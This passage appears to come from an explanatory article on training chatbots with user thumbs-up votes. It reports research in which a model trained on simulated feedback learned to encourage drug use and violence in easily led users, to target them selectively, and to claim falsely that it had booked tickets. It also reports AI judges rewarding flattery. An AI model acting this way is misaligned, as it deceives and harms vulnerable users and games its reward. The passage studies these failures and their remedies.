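(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

Flattery wins once w exceeds 1/3. If inverse propensity weighting reduced the 2-point preference to 1 point, the threshold would rise to 1/2. The developer would have more room for error but could still set w too high.

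### Simulated users who rewarded manipulation

Researchers had already shown in simulations that training on votes could teach worse habits than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on positive and negative feedback. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings, so no votes were missing. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. In another test, a booking tool failed in a way users couldn't see, and the chatbot learned to claim it had booked their tickets.

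In one version, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and earlier messages, and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Averaging over all users doesn't prevent this, because a reward model scores each response based on the conversation. A harmful reply that pleases 2% of all users may please nearly everyone whose messages suggest that they are easily led. Propensity weighting would estimate that approval more accurately, but the chatbot would still be rewarded just as much for targeting these users.

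Williams and colleagues had limited success with safeguards. Drawing up to 75% of the training data from safety datasets improved the models' scores on standard safety tests but didn't reduce the harmful behavior much. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking test, however, the chatbot stopped lying but tried to talk users out of booking instead.

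The simulations don't measure how many real users would reward such behavior. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that one was unrealistic. Deployed systems have since shown milder behavior. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, and Cursor's coding agent learned to avoid penalties, but neither company was testing whether its model would target vulnerable people.

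Sharma and colleagues tested a standard reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts chosen to invite disempowering answers, such as ones that make a moral decision for the user. Choosing by its scores did not much change the share of disempowering answers. A reward model trained for more than user approval may therefore avoid encouraging such answers without doing much to prevent them.

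### What users notice that models miss

Users can also spot faults that a model would miss, because they know what they wanted and may have tried the answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted four kinds of error in answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics. They asked models to revise the answers with or without a simulated user's correction. They repeated the test with 1,000 examples of real written feedback from public chats.

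| Share of faults fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

A message saying only that the answer was wrong, which is about as informative as a thumbs-down, helped less. In a smaller test with this message, the larger model fixed 89.7% of planted errors, up from 86.3%, and the smaller model fixed 59.5%, up from 49.2%.

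Language-model judges often missed these improvements. Among real complaints where only the revision made with feedback fixed the fault, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It seemed to favour changes in style over corrections to content. However, another model had labelled which revisions fixed the fault, and its labels on real complaints agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. Agreement was much better for planted errors, where the judge chose the right revision 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one.

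Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested feedback only while models were revising answers, and they expect it to help in training too. When Liu and colleagues trained models on it, the results were mixed. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite responses that users had complained about, either with or without seeing the complaint, then trained Vicuna-7B on the rewrites. For one collection of chats, the trained model scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, when GPT-4o mini had seen the complaints and 6.38 when it hadn't. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, including the complaints lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4. Vicuna-7B had scored 26.0 before this training.

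GPT-4 graded both tests. Its blind spots might explain the low WildBench score, but the scores it gave on MT-Bench improved. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users state their wishes clearly, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Another method, closer to training on votes, simply encouraged praised responses and discouraged criticised ones. It hardly changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score, but it improved Mistral-7B's results on most of the tests.

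### Combining votes with other rewards

Votes may be more useful for finding faults than for defining a good response. A developer can send responses with a thumbs-down to an expert, or to a program that runs any code they contain, and then train the chatbot on the corrected versions. An unfair thumbs-down wastes the checker's time, but it doesn't directly reward flattery. Propensity weighting can help the developer decide which faults to fix first by estimating how common each one is among all users.

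If votes are part of the reward, a minimum standard is safer than a weighted sum, in which popularity can make up for a false answer. Han and colleagues suggested such a standard for hearts, and a developer can likewise use votes only to rank responses that have already scored well enough for accuracy and safety. If the flattering reply fails that check, its popularity doesn't matter. But the chatbot may learn to exploit gaps in the check, as the simulated booking assistant did.

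An AI judge can also reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed these values. Emphasising them raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points.

The same researchers suggest checking whether the user's claim is valid in each preference example, then reweighting the data so that it doesn't reward agreement when the user needs correcting. These weights have a different purpose from inverse propensity weights, which are based on an estimate of how people vote. To choose the new weights, the developer must decide how much the chatbot should correct its users, which depends on the chatbot's purpose and can't be estimated from a log.

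Asking users for their verdicts later would make votes a better measure of long-term benefit. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A company could ask a random sample of users a week later whether the advice had worked, and use propensity weighting to adjust for those who didn't reply. Counting return visits would be a poor substitute, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the flattering chatbots. Even if every user replied, the survey would leave out the other person in the quarrel, so the developer would have to protect that person's interests with a separate rule or reward.
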